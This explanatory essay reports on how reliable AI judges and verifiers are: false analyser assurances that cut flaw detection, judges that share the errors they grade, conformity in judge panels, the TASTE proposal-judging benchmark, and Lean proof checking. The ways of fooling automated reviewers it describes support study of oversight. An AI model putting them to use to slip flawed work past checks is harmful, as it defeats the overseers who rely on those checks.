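AI judges can trust the wrong source, even though they do not get bored and a developer can run thousands of them at once. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models pairs of functions from real software, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were wrong, giving either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

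Models were up to 19 percentage points less likely to detect real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, since the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. An assurance, by contrast, can lead a reviewer to think there is no need to look. Wrong all-clears also did more harm than false alarms among the radiologists in the Nottingham experiment.

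Telling models to treat assurances as unverified claims worked in early tests but failed on new code. Liu and Gao had more success when a model checked each note separately and then saw which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

A judge may also share the mistake it is supposed to catch. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an expensive AI judge that praised a bug in a program for handling time intervals. When the judge had to write the program itself, it succeeded once in three attempts, and its failed attempts contained versions of the same mistake. A cheaper judge succeeded all three times and was harder to fool. Three attempts prove little about either model, but having a judge solve some of the problems first is an easy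 way to check whether it is fit to grade them.

Panels of AI judges can conform, too. In the experiments by Carro's team, three copies of one model read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% for the minority and 5% for the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The researchers had instructed some of the judges to hold false beliefs, so the low accuracy is a poor measure of what the models know. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, however, became more accurate through discussion.

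All these tasks had right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research, where there is no right answer to look up. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models did about as well as guessing.

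Some of the models' mistakes look like human ones. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing.

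Newer models do not necessarily judge better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The 77% for humans measures agreement rather than correctness. Before discussion, and with no selection for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues chose the pairs on which experts were most likely to agree, but experts can agree on a proposal that would produce nothing useful. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict the experts' taste, including any bias they share.

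### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a proof assistant can replace a judge who might be swayed by a confident tone, a long list of citations or a famous name. This is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To use one, somebody has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to verify AI research, with proof assistants at the top and the opinion of an AI model near the bottom.

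On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus.

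A human referee can easily miss a wrong sign, particularly in a polished argument, but a proof assistant will reject any step that depends on one. Somebody has to follow the arguments in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code line by line. If each manuscript took two weeks, one referee would need about 16 years.

When a proof is written in code that a program such as Lean can check, people no longer need to check the proof themselves, but they do need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero, and a programmer represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean will accept a proof even if the software allows overdrafts, because natural numbers cannot be negative and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them.

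A correct and important theorem can be narrower than its headline. OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, published in September 2026, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science explains in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). It does not cover a fluid with no outside force, a case that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved in November, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Readers have to notice the condition about the force to know what each proof shows.

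Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof fills hundreds. But checking the statement still takes expertise, and biases can affect it too. A mathematician who expects that a famous problem has been solved may read the statement less critically. Proof assistants also don't assess whether a result matters. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as one that people have sought for a century, so mathematicians still have to decide which of the 722 manuscripts deserve attention.

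### Advice that has no proof

Most professional advice depends on facts about the world, and no proof assistant can check those. Suppose an AI recommends a blood thinner for a 70-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. If the drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, a computer could verify that it prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds. But the computer could not verify that the diagnosis is right, that this patient resembles the people in the trials, or that the patient would rather risk a bleed than a stroke.

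Policy advice has the same gap. A proof might show that a tax would raise £2 billion if nobody changed their behaviour, but the dispute is usually about how much behaviour will change. AI safety research is harder still in some respects. Baig's team points out that it often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not yet exist, so there may be nothing to test the forecast against.

Some safety work has an external check. Anthropic has used AI agents to reduce specific faults in other models, choosing problems where a benchmark score shows whether a fix has worked. It contrasts these with tasks where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass. Choosing problems this way makes the work safer to automate, but it leaves out the questions that are hardest to oversee.

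Running a program on new data or repeating an experiment in a laboratory is a useful check that falls between proof and opinion. Such checks require the system to provide more than a conclusion. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that about 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.
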